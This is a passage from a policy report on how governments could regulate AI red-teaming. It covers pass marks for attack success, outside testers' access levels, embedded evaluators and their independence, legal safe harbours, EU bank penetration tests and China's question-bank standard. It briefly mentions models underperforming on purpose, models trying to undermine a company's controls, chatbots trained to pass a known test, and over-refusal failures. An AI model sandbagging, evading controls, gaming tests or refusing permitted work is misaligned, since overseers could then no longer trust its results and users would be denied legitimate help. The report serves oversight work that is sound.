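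A regulator could set a limit for one specified test, and Chinese regulators already use numerical pass marks. For example, a rule could require 3,000 varied attempts, drawn from a collection the developer has not seen, against the version the public will use. People would check every reply the judge flagged and a random sample of the rest. If they confirmed no successes, the regulator could be reasonably confident that attacks of that kind succeed less than about 0.1 per cent of the time. This would be a useful minimum standard, but at a true rate of 0.1 per cent, someone with 1,000 independent tries would still have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The rule would therefore also need to limit how many tries an account gets before the developer steps in.

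For the gravest harms, a regulator could set a rule that doesn't depend on an attack success rate. If testers found a repeatable way to get working help with a biological weapon, the rule could forbid release until the developer had blocked that method and the testers had tried again. Experts would have to define "working help" beforehand. UK AISI similarly planned to decide in advance which results would put a model over a threshold. The rule would also have to require a minimum amount of testing, because a developer could otherwise comply by testing very little.

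A rule could also set thresholds for dangerous abilities if it named the test, required testing a version of the model without refusal training, and fixed how to score any remaining refusals. The thresholds would need frequent revision. OpenAI, for example, is already considering retiring two of its four practical biology tests because they may have become too easy for models. A high score could justify stricter safeguards, but regulators would need more than a low score to justify removing them.

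Regulators could require comparable reporting before they agree on a pass mark. Developers could report attack success rates after 1, 10 and 100 tries, broken down by the seriousness of the harm, and the judge's error rates in scoring each model's responses. They could also report how often the model mentioned that it might be in a test.

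## Outside testers: access, independence and legal risk

Outside testers can check whether a developer chose weak attacks or a lenient judge, but only if they have enough access to the model. Most mandates that mention outside testing do not specify who qualifies, what testers may see or what protects them from lawsuits. The White House commitments called for independent experts without defining independence, and California's SB 53 only requires developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. The EU Code of Practice has the most detailed rule, but it still lets each company decide how much access is appropriate.

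### The Code's rule and its two exemptions

Companies that sign the Code promise to have independent external evaluators assess their most capable models, in addition to running their own tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the rule, these evaluators must have relevant technical expertise and follow strict security and confidentiality protocols.

The Code's exception for models "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model applies here too. A company is also exempt if it cannot find qualified evaluators after a reasonable search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model is safe enough to release.

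The search exemption could be easy to abuse, because the company sets the terms for testers. If it offers them a week of access through an ordinary chat window, under a strict confidentiality agreement, the best ones may decline, and the company can then report that it found nobody. The AI Office would have to examine the terms offered as well as the search.

Under the Code, evaluators who take part should get adequate access, information, time and resources, such as the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, its written reasoning, its internal calculations, relevant training data and the results of earlier tests. The company may not store or analyse the test prompts and the model's replies without the evaluators' permission. Otherwise it could train its next model on the test questions.

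### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to work out what "appropriate" access means in practice. They proposed three levels of access, each including everything in the level before it.

| Level | What testers can do | What they can find |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read replies and written reasoning, with filters off and on a version without refusal training | Obvious weaknesses, some jailbreaks and a rough limit on the model's abilities |
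| Grey-box | Fine-tune the model on their own data, see how likely it is to choose each next word, and see how its filters respond | Abilities that prompts alone do not bring out, weak points in the filters, and more precise failure rates |
| White-box | Read and change the model's internal calculations, and train it towards any goal they choose | Harmful behaviour that prompts miss entirely, and signs that the model is underperforming on purpose |

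Suppose a model begins a dangerous answer, instead of refusing, once in every 1,000 tries. A black-box tester needs about 3,000 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing this at least once. A grey-box tester can read the probability of the opening words directly. A white-box tester can also calculate which change to a prompt would make the dangerous answer more likely, rather than guessing.

The levels also differ in how much testers learn about the company. Testers with black-box access get a list of its safeguards and some measures of how well they work. White-box access adds the company's full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data. Charnock and colleagues would give testers at least 20 business days for black-box and grey-box access, and longer for white-box access. They consider black-box access suitable for a minor update, grey-box access for a model with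 much greater abilities, and white-box access when the decision to release depends on the evaluation.

The evidence for white-box testing comes from openly available models, whose parameters anyone can download. Charnock and colleagues found no case of an outside evaluator trying it on a closed model. They therefore class white-box access as beyond the state of the art, grey-box access as the current state of the art, and black-box access as the minimum under the Code.

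Their reading is careful but open to dispute, as they acknowledge. The Code's examples of access include activations and gradients, which are parts of the model's internal calculations. In the paper's scheme, grey-box testers may see some activations, but only white-box testers get full access to both. An evaluator could therefore cite the Code's examples to request white-box access, which a company could refuse by citing the paper.

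### Why companies limit access

Companies have good security reasons to be cautious about giving outside testers access. A tester who can fine-tune a model or study its filters learns how to get past them, and that knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. A dishonest tester could also use an unrestricted version of the model to plan a cyberattack.

Giving outside testers more access can also expose a company's secrets. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and competitors can learn from the training data which choices worked. Evaluators who test models for several companies might carry what they learn from one to another, even without meaning to.

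Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries. Testers can work in a secure room on site, or through an interface while the model stays on the company's servers. Their accounts can expire automatically, and the company can log what they do. Some tools that would let testers study a model without seeing its secrets are still too inefficient for companies to rely on widely.

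These measures do less to reduce the time that outside testing takes. Staff have to supervise the testers, and a long evaluation can delay a release. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 12 weeks after Fable 5, so an evaluation lasting 20 business days would have taken up a third of that time. The model may also change during those four weeks, so that the public gets a different version from the one outsiders tested.

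### What testers got in practice

The Future of Life Institute compared outside testing of eight companies' models from 2025, relying partly on the companies' survey answers. The table shows the five companies for which the institute found some outside testing. The period for Anthropic comes from Charnock and colleagues.

| Company and model | Outside testers | Deepest access reported | Longest period | Publication |
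|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Early version of the model | About a week | After company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations | No refusal training or filters | Two to three weeks | After company review, or freely for tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Filters off | Three to five weeks | Google's staff wrote the reports |
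| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | No refusal training or filters | More than five weeks | After company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese government research academy | No refusal training or filters | Not stated | Freely after release |

The comparison lists no outside testing of Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The companies may have arranged some without mentioning it.

All the access in the table is black-box by Charnock's definition. Government testers sometimes got more access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI details of how their safeguards worked, including known weaknesses and the scores that filters assigned to prompts, which let the testers look for weak points directly.

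The table also shows why "external testing" can be a misleading label. Google DeepMind let outsiders choose how to attack the model, but its own experts rated how harmful the replies were and wrote the reports. OpenAI had the final say over which parts of evaluators' reports went into its system card, although METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, published its full report separately. OpenAI had also put GPT-5 into wide internal use before its outside testers finished.

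xAI's five weeks look generous beside Anthropic's one. But xAI did not name its evaluators, so nobody outside the company can ask them what they did with the time.

### The UK's early access to American models

UK AISI tested Anthropic's most advanced models before release until September 2026, when the company launched Mythos 5.1 without submitting it. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Only American organisations had access to the model, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners abroad. The institute tested OpenAI's Astra the same week. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers.

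Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their next models with the institute until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that the administration had reversed its position.

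After the reversal, the companies may share new models with the institute before release, but they do not have to. The Code of Practice does not guarantee the institute access either. It requires signatories to use qualified outside evaluators but lets them choose which ones, so a signatory could satisfy the rule with American testers alone.

### Evaluators inside the company

The break-ins during hacking tests that summer strengthened the case for letting outsiders examine more than a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do serious harm while only the company's staff are using it. Safety also depends heavily on how the company monitors its models, which a tester cannot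 learn by questioning a model.

In September, the heads of several leading companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, called for embedded evaluators. These are outsiders with employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. More than 100 people, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, then signed a letter on how this should work, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum is a group of 12 research organisations, and the letter has five conditions:

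- Evaluators should have no owner, significant other business or results-based payment that ties them to the company.
- Each company should use several evaluators with different expertise, and let them report disagreements.
- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, with only limited and temporary redactions.
- Companies should not retaliate over unwelcome findings, and evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding.
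- Evaluators should see what the company's own senior risk staff see, apart from sensitive customer data.

The conditions cover who the evaluators are and what they can see, but leave open what they should test and which result would be bad enough to stop a release. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up the difficulty. As one solution, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's own safety claims. If a company claims to monitor every internal use of a model, for instance, evaluators could look for an unmonitored use. This would give them a definite question to answer, though a company that claims very little would be hard to prove wrong.

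OpenAI began a pilot in November with four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for secure on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's controls during training, testing and internal use. Apollo had three days for Astra. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, including how well they detect deception and manipulation.

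OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's decision to run the pilot and its choice of evaluators, but agreed that the pilot fell short of Altman's pledge.

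Apollo did secure the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which makes restricted access less of a problem for readers. If Apollo finds nothing wrong but reports that it could not examine part of the training process, readers will know that the result does not cover that part.

### Who counts as independent

The AI Office has started to define independence in more detail. On 15 July 2026, it presented a proposal for scoring outside evaluators to experts from 19 organisations. It described the proposal that October in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators need to know the subject, such as biology or hacking, and have the skills to assess systemic risks. They must also be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence.

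Participants received the proposal well but raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office replied at the workshop and in a written report, which it said reflected its current view and could change.

Financial independence is particularly hard to score because the developer chooses the evaluators and may also pay them, as Google DeepMind does. Disqualifying every paid evaluator might leave few besides government bodies and charities, but ignoring payment could give a good score to an evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer.

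Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that even evaluators with charitable funding are too close to the industry. According to the paper, many of the Forum's members depend on donors from the effective altruism movement, and staff move between the evaluators, the companies and those donors. For example, Page Hedley, who heads the Forum member Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics.

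*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) also criticises AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. These ties do not show that any evaluator softened a finding, and some movement between jobs is unavoidable because few people understand these models without having worked in the field. But a standard could require a waiting period before evaluators take jobs with companies they have tested, and OpenAI's protocols mention "cool off periods".

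Bak-Coleman's most difficult objection is that an evaluator who criticises a company may not be invited back. No disclosure form can remove that worry, but a regulator could reduce it by assigning evaluators whom companies had to accept.

The AI Office will take up some of these questions at a workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether a regulator should grade embedded evaluators, whether they should rotate, and how long a company may delay publication. An earlier notice, the Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), explains that the July proposal did not cover independent experts whom the Commission might appoint for its own tests. Evaluators could therefore face different requirements depending on whether a company or the Commission hires them.

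### Testers without an invitation

Invited evaluators work under a contract, but other researchers have only an ordinary account and its terms of service. These terms often forbid what red-teamers do. OpenAI's, for example, prohibit users from bypassing its safety measures. A company can suspend a researcher's account during a study, and a researcher who opens another to finish the work takes a greater legal risk.

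The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. The Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021, so breaking a website's terms is now less likely to be a crime. In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. However, this policy does not stop companies from suing, and it covers only research into security flaws. A researcher who shows that a chatbot gives women worse career advice has found a harmful behaviour that many people would call a red-teaming result, but it is not a security flaw.

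In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They asked companies for two promises:

- a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue good-faith researchers who followed its rules for reporting flaws;
- a technical safe harbour, under which it would not suspend their accounts for such research.

More than 350 people signed an accompanying open letter. Criminals could pretend to be researchers, so Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants, or that companies could offer a fair appeal after a suspension. The protection would depend on people's behaviour, so a company could still act against someone who used a jailbreak to cause harm. Some companies already had safe harbours for security research, but these did not always cover research into other kinds of harm,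 and a company could reserve the right to decide who had acted in good faith.

The EU Code of Practice has a limited version of this idea. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who study their models after release. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse user data or endanger the public, and must follow the company's procedure for reporting flaws. The company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. But the company sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, so a student who finds a jailbreak with an ordinary account would probably not be protected.

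Researchers also sought an exemption from American copyright law, which forbids people to break digital locks on protected works, including software. The US Copyright Office recommends exemptions every three years, and in 2024 it considered one for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Justice Department's computer crime section supported the exemption, but the Office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, followed that advice.

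The Office did not dispute that the research was valuable. It concluded that the main obstacles, such as account suspensions and terms of service, came from companies' control over their own platforms, so an exemption from the rule on digital locks would not have removed them. Promises from companies or a new law are therefore more important for researchers than another petition.

### Testing for child abuse images

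A company's permission is not enough to protect testers when the test itself could be a crime. NIST's 2024 guide to generative AI lists synthetic child sexual abuse material among the risks developers should manage. The most direct test would be to prompt an image generator for such material and see whether it produces any. But in the United States, producing or possessing realistic images of this kind is a serious crime even if they are computer-generated, and federal law has no general exemption for testers.

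Developers can test indirectly by checking whether a model produces adult sexual images and, separately, whether it can depict children. If it can do both, it may be able to combine them. But these checks do not show whether the safeguards against that combination work. Prosecutors might well decide not to charge a company that was trying to prevent abuse, but its lawyers cannot count on that.

The UK faced the same problem and later changed its law. In November 2025, the government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models for this ability under strict conditions. The same approach would apply to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The amendment makes testing lawful for authorised organisations but does not require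 developers to do it. The NSPCC, a children's charity, argued that testing should be compulsory.

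## Rules that specify the test: European banks and Chinese AI services

Some regulators have described a test in detail. EU financial law specifies how long testers must attack a bank, how experienced they must be and what the bank must do with their findings, but it sets no pass mark. China's standard for generative AI services sets pass marks as exact percentages but does not specify an attacker for testers to imitate.

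### How a central bank method became law

The Bank of England and other British regulators have used a testing scheme called CBEST since 2014. Vigilance Security Magazine's *Bank of England works with CREST to deliver cyber security framework* described it at its launch as the first of its kind led by any central bank. One accredited company studies who might attack a financial firm and how. Another then carries out the attacks, and the regulator oversees the process. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* calls the scheme "a guiding framework rather than a detailed prescriptive methodology".

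The European Central Bank (ECB) and the euro area's national central banks followed with a similar scheme, TIBER-EU, which they set out in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2018). In December 2022, the European Union adopted the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires important financial firms to undergo such tests. Legislators relied on the existing method, telling financial supervisors to write the technical rules "in accordance with the TIBER-EU framework".

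The result was the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which came into force that July. Several of its details come from experience with earlier tests, including the 12-week minimum for the attack and the advice to assign at least two officials to each test. The legislators who wrote "adversarial testing" into the AI Act had no comparable experience to draw on.

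The central banks have since adapted their framework to the law, adding its deadlines and publishing guidance based on numerous earlier tests, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025). Only DORA and its technical rules are binding, as the ECB (2025) reminded large banks, so the central banks can improve their advice without new legislation.

### A bank's test from start to finish

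The duty covers systemically important banks, the operators of key market infrastructure, and the largest payment firms, trading venues and insurers. Authorities can exempt a firm if its risks don't justify a test, and they can add other firms. Covered firms must normally undergo a test at least every three years.

An authority starts the process by notifying the bank. The bank then has six months to list its critical functions, such as payments, identify the computer systems behind them and propose which to test. The authority must approve the choice. Only the bank's board and a small control team know about the test, because the staff who defend its systems would otherwise be unusually alert.

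Next, an outside company spends about four weeks gathering intelligence. It looks for leaked passwords, web addresses that imitate the bank's, and information for sale on the dark web. It also describes the most likely attackers, their motives and their usual methods. The control team then chooses at least three scenarios, which together must cover interrupting a service, tampering with data and stealing data. At most one scenario may use an invented threat.

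Suppose one scenario has a criminal gang trying to send money out of the bank. The testers agree on a "flag", a specific objective such as being able to create a payment. They might trick an employee by email, take over that employee's computer and move from there towards the payment system. They attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks and report progress every week.

If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to the internal network, so that they still have time to test the defences further in. Testers of AI models get similar help when a developer gives them a version without refusal training. The banking rules require the final report to list every leg-up, so officials can tell whether the testers got in without help. The report must also list the flags the testers missed and the techniques that failed.

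The testers have four weeks after the attack ends to write their report. Within ten weeks of the attack's end, the defenders must write their own report and replay the attack with the testers. The two teams also carry out a joint exercise, called purple teaming, on weaknesses they found or had no time to test. Once the authority has accepted both reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan. For every finding, the plan must give the cause, the proposed repair, who is responsible and the risk of not fixing it.

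Finally, the authority issues an attestation that the test followed the rules. The attestation records the dates, the functions tested, the length of the attack and whether the bank used its own staff as testers. The ECB's *What is TIBER-EU?* states that "the outcome is not a pass or fail," and the attestation does not record how well the bank did. A bank can receive the same attestation whether its testers reached every flag or none.

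The attestation is still useful because it lets authorities in different EU countries accept the same test, so a bank that operates in five countries does not have to repeat it in each one. AI developers have no equivalent document to show to American, British and European officials.

### Who may attack a bank

An external team needs a manager with at least five years' experience of penetration testing and red-teaming, and two more testers with at least two years each. Together, they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments. The testers must also provide five references and carry insurance against misconduct and negligence. The separate intelligence company must provide three references.

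Banks that the ECB classes as significant must always hire outside testers. Other banks can use their own staff if the authority agrees, but must hire outsiders for every third test. All banks must get the threat intelligence for the test from an outside company. These rules are stricter than those in the EU Code of Practice for AI.

If a bank cannot find a team that meets all the criteria, it may hire a less experienced one, as long as it reduces the resulting risks. The Code gives AI developers a similar exemption. For banks, however, the banking authority sees the evidence about the testers before the bank signs a contract, and can block the choice.

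### What this much detail costs

A test would take about 14 months, not counting the authority's time for approvals, if a bank used its full six months to prepare and then needed four weeks for intelligence, 12 for the attack, ten for the reports and replay, and eight for the repair plan. The attack phase alone takes at least as long as the gap between Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

The European Commission warns that testing live systems can also crash them and lose or expose data, which is one reason it requires the tests only of firms important enough to justify the risk. Testers may not attack systems outside the agreed scope without authorisation. The rules also call for kill switches, and for testers to remove any malicious software they installed.

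Even a long test can become out of date. A commentator in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* called CBEST tests "limited point in time assessments", although 13 of them had identified 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 each. The commentator wanted firms to add continuous automated testing. British regulators make the findings useful for longer by publishing common lessons every year, most recently in the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025). Untested firms can learn from these lessons without anyone revealing a particular bank's weaknesses.

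### China's question banks and pass marks

China regulated generative AI services in July 2023, and less than eight months later TC260, its technical committee for cybersecurity standards, published a detailed test. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) sets out how providers are to assess a service before they file it with the authorities. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, has nearly the same numbers and took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters included staff from Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and other companies whose services it covers.

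The standard is formally a recommendation, but it supports the official filing process. According to a 2024 Wall Street Journal report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, most generative models in China need the internet regulator's approval before public release.

Both texts list the same 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, terrorism and pornography;
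- nine kinds of discrimination;
- five commercial violations, such as copyright infringement;
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation;
- two failures of accuracy or reliability, for services with stricter safety needs, such as medical information.

Providers must write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and update them at least monthly. They need 50 questions for each of the first 17 risks and 20 for each of the other 14. That accounts for 1,130 questions, and providers can distribute the remaining 870 as they like.

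The provider then draws at least 1,000 questions at random and has people check the answers. At least 90 per cent of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. A second check uses keywords and classifiers on at least 1,000 questions and has the same pass mark. Both checks apply to the model's raw output, so a provider can't pass by adding a filter that removes bad answers.

The provider tests refusals with two more question banks, each containing at least 500 questions. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, including some about Chinese history, ethnicity and the political system. The provider tries at least 300 questions from each bank, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those from the first and no more than 5 per cent of those from the second. A model that refuses everything therefore fails, as in NIST's pilot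 with television spoilers.

### A service that fails twice

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot, finds it too cautious, retrains it to refuse less often, and tests it again.

| Check | Pass mark | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, judged by people | At least 900 of 1,000 | 920 | 915 |
| Acceptable answers, judged by software | At least 900 of 1,000 | 940 | 935 |
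| Refusals of questions it should refuse | At least 285 of 300 | 291 | 282 |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | At most 15 of 300 | 24 | 12 |

The first version fails because it refuses 8 per cent of the harmless questions. The second version fixes that problem but now refuses only 94 per cent of the questions it should refuse, so it fails too. A third version that refused 287 of the questions it should refuse and 14 of the harmless ones would pass, if its other scores also met the required marks. Under the 2025 standard, a model must meet every one of these marks to comply on output safety.

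A model that gives an unacceptable answer to every question about gender discrimination, but behaves perfectly otherwise, could still pass. If the main bank has 2,000 questions and 50 are on that subject, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them, and the model will score around 97.5 per cent. If 20 of the 500 questions it should refuse are also about gender discrimination, it will wrongly answer about 12 in a sample of 300, or 4 per cent, so it will usually pass this check as well.

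The pass marks also give every failure the same weight. A provider can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, whether these are clumsy remarks about people from a certain region or incitement to terrorism. A separate limit for each risk would have exposed both problems, but the provider would have needed far more questions per risk to measure each failure rate precisely.

### Training to the test

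A question bank like this measures how a model responds to direct questions of known kinds. It is good for checking whether a new version is worse than the last. It measures much less of what a determined attacker could achieve by rephrasing a question, building up to it over a long conversation or trying again. The standard calls for providers to watch for malicious inputs in a running service, but sets no limit on how often such attacks may succeed. The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 scheme would class the test as a benchmark, not red-teaming.

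The 2025 standard also suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. This is sensible, but the standard does not require developers to keep the questions used for training out of the final test. A developer could take every question the model got wrong, write an acceptable answer and train the model on the pairs. The model's score would rise even if it still failed when someone asked the same thing in different words. Monthly updates to the bank help only if the new questions differ from the old ones in more than wording.

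Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* relays a Wall Street Journal report that specialised agencies already help companies train chatbots to pass the test, much as tutors prepare students for an exam. Some of this work may make the models behave as the government wants outside the test too, but a pass rate on questions the developer already knows cannot show whether it does.

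Even with published numbers, companies have had to guess what the regulator wants. According to the 2024 report quoted by Language Log, the regulator was asking companies for 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, at least ten times the written minimum, and for 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would refuse. Someone at one company, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, said that it failed the first time for unclear reasons and passed after "a bit of guessing and adjusting", which took months. These accounts are anonymous and predate the 2025 standard, but they suggest that officials were applying criteria that weren't in the written rules.

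One Chinese rule addresses repeated attempts by an attacker, which a pass rate cannot. Under TC260's 2024 text, a provider should take measures such as suspending service when a user enters prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt would have only about a 5 per cent chance of working within five independent attempts. But the attacker could open more accounts, and the provider might suspend innocent users. The 2025 standard keeps the principle but lets providers set the thresholds.

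### Both regimes against the seven items

| | EU bank tests | Chinese AI standard |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Live systems behind critical functions, with the authority's approval | The model's own output, in every language and medium the service supports |
| Threat model | Profiles of likely attackers and at least three scenarios | 31 kinds of unacceptable content; no attacker |
| Testers | Minimum experience; outsiders at least every third test | The provider or a company it hires, under the 2024 text |
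| Effort | At least 12 weeks of attack | Minimum numbers of questions |
| Scoring | Flags reached or missed, with any help recorded | Shares of acceptable answers and of refusals |
| Pass mark | None, but a repair plan for every finding | 90%, 95% and 5% |
| Report | Findings and repair plan to the authority | Assessment report to the authorities when the provider files the service |

Together, the two regimes fill every row, which none of the AI laws and commitments of 2023 and 2024 had done. However, the entries under effort and scoring suit very different kinds of test. Another country could easily copy the Chinese numbers, but it would learn little from them about the dangers that most worry Western governments. Under TC260's 2024 text, providers should pay attention to self-replication, malware and biological or chemical weapons, but none of these is among the 31 risks that the pass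 marks cover.

The Chinese provider also has more control over its result than the European bank does. It writes the questions and, under the 2024 text, can mark the answers itself, although three senior people must sign the report. In a bank's test, an outside company proposes the scenarios, and officials approve them before the attack begins.

### What AI regulators could borrow from banking

The banking method depends on a fairly well-defined target. A bank can list its critical functions and the systems behind them, and everyone agrees that a stranger should not be able to create payments. A general-purpose model has no such list, because the same model may write software, answer medical questions and act as a companion, and its developer may not know about many of the products that other companies have built on it.

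Banks also know a good deal about their attackers, because criminals have been robbing them online for decades and an intelligence company can study real gangs and their methods. There are far fewer past cases of someone using a chatbot to make a biological weapon. The banking rules allow one speculative scenario in a test, but most scenarios for a new model's most serious risks would be speculative.

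Bank tests and AI tests can differ in how far testers may go. A bank's testers can carry an attack almost to the point of theft. For hacking, AI testers can do something similar by setting a flag inside a simulated company's network. But testers can't release a virus to find out whether a model's instructions work. They have to rely on experts' judgement or harmless substitutes, which brings back the scoring disagreements that a flag avoids.

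Repairs to an AI model can also be less complete than repairs to a bank's systems. If testers entered a bank through an outdated server, the bank can replace the server and the testers can check that the route is closed. After a developer trains a model to resist one jailbreak, a slightly different version of that jailbreak may still work.

Many of the procedural rules would still work for AI. A regulator could approve the attackers and scenarios before testing starts, set minimum experience for the whole team, and require a repair plan for each finding and a report of failed attacks and any help the testers received. The EU Code's usual minimum of 20 business days is a third of the time a bank's testers spend on the attack alone.

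A regulator could also test secretly, by having testers attack a released model through ordinary accounts without warning the staff who monitor misuse. This would show how long the company took to notice and how it responded. Developers increasingly rely on this kind of monitoring, and a question bank cannot test it. The testers would need legal protection, and a small control team inside the company would need to be able to stop the test if it became dangerous.

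## Whether vague mandates sped up or distorted the method

EU banking supervisors had used their testing method for years before legislators made it compulsory, whereas AI regulators asked for red-teaming first and expected a method to follow. Supporters thought this would speed up its development, while critics thought it would steer testers towards whatever reassured officials. Both could be right, since a mandate can lead to more testing without making the tests better.

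### What would count as evidence

Timing alone doesn't show that a mandate led to a method, because the method's inventors may have been working on it anyway. Better evidence would be that they gave the mandate as their reason, that companies more exposed to the law changed more than others, or that the work stopped when the mandate ended.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman compared American employers in this way in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990). She asked why so many of them had introduced formal grievance procedures for non-union staff after the civil rights laws of the 1960s, even though those laws did not require it. The procedures spread at different rates, depending on an employer's closeness to the public sphere, its size and how separate its personnel department was. Edelman argued that these features made an employer more vulnerable to the expectations the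 laws had created.

A similar study of AI would be difficult because few companies build the most capable models, and most of them sell in both the United States and Europe. The EU Code of Practice offers a partial comparison. According to Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn’t Break the AI Act*, more than 20 companies signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while Meta declined and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. But Meta must still comply with the AI Act, so comparing it with the signatories could show the effect of the Code but not of the law. The compliance scores for the White House commitments can't show what changed either, because there are no equivalent scores from before the companies signed.

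### The order of events

| Period | Mandates and promises | Methods and institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to early 2023 | None specific to AI red-teaming | Microsoft sets up its AI Red Team; DeepMind automates attacks; Anthropic hires crowdworkers; OpenAI invites experts to test GPT-4 |
| July to November 2023 | White House commitments, Executive Order 14110 and G7 code | Frontier Model Forum and its first definition; DEF CON contest; British and American AI safety institutes |
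| May to July 2024 | Seoul commitments and EU AI Act | NIST's guide to generative AI and draft on misuse |
| November 2024 to January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | OpenAI and Microsoft publish their procedures; the Forum separates red-teaming from benchmarks |
| July to September 2025 | AI Act's duty to test takes effect; California passes SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
| April to August 2026 | Executive Order 14409; AI Office gains enforcement powers | Classified US hacking tests; AI Office's proposed criteria for evaluators |
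| September to November 2026 | California's experts recommend mandatory standards | OpenAI's pilot with embedded evaluators |

The first row is the strongest evidence against giving the mandates too much credit, because the main methods were in use before the White House asked for anything. Specialists already wanted outside testing too. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey from May 2023, two months before the White House commitments, in which 98 per cent of respondents agreed, at least somewhat, that leading AI labs should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models.

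### Who gave a mandate as the reason

The mandates' influence is clearest in official guidance. NIST published its 2024 documents because the executive order required it to, and the EU's experts wrote the Code because the AI Act called for one. The mandates also led to some private work. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to explain how it meets its legal duties, and Charnock and colleagues designed their three levels of access to interpret a phrase in the Code.

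The reporting rule under Executive Order 14110 never got beyond a proposal, and NIST had not finished its red-teaming guidelines when the order ended. The companies kept testing afterward, which suggests that the order had driven the government's work more than theirs, although they were also preparing for the EU's rules at the time.

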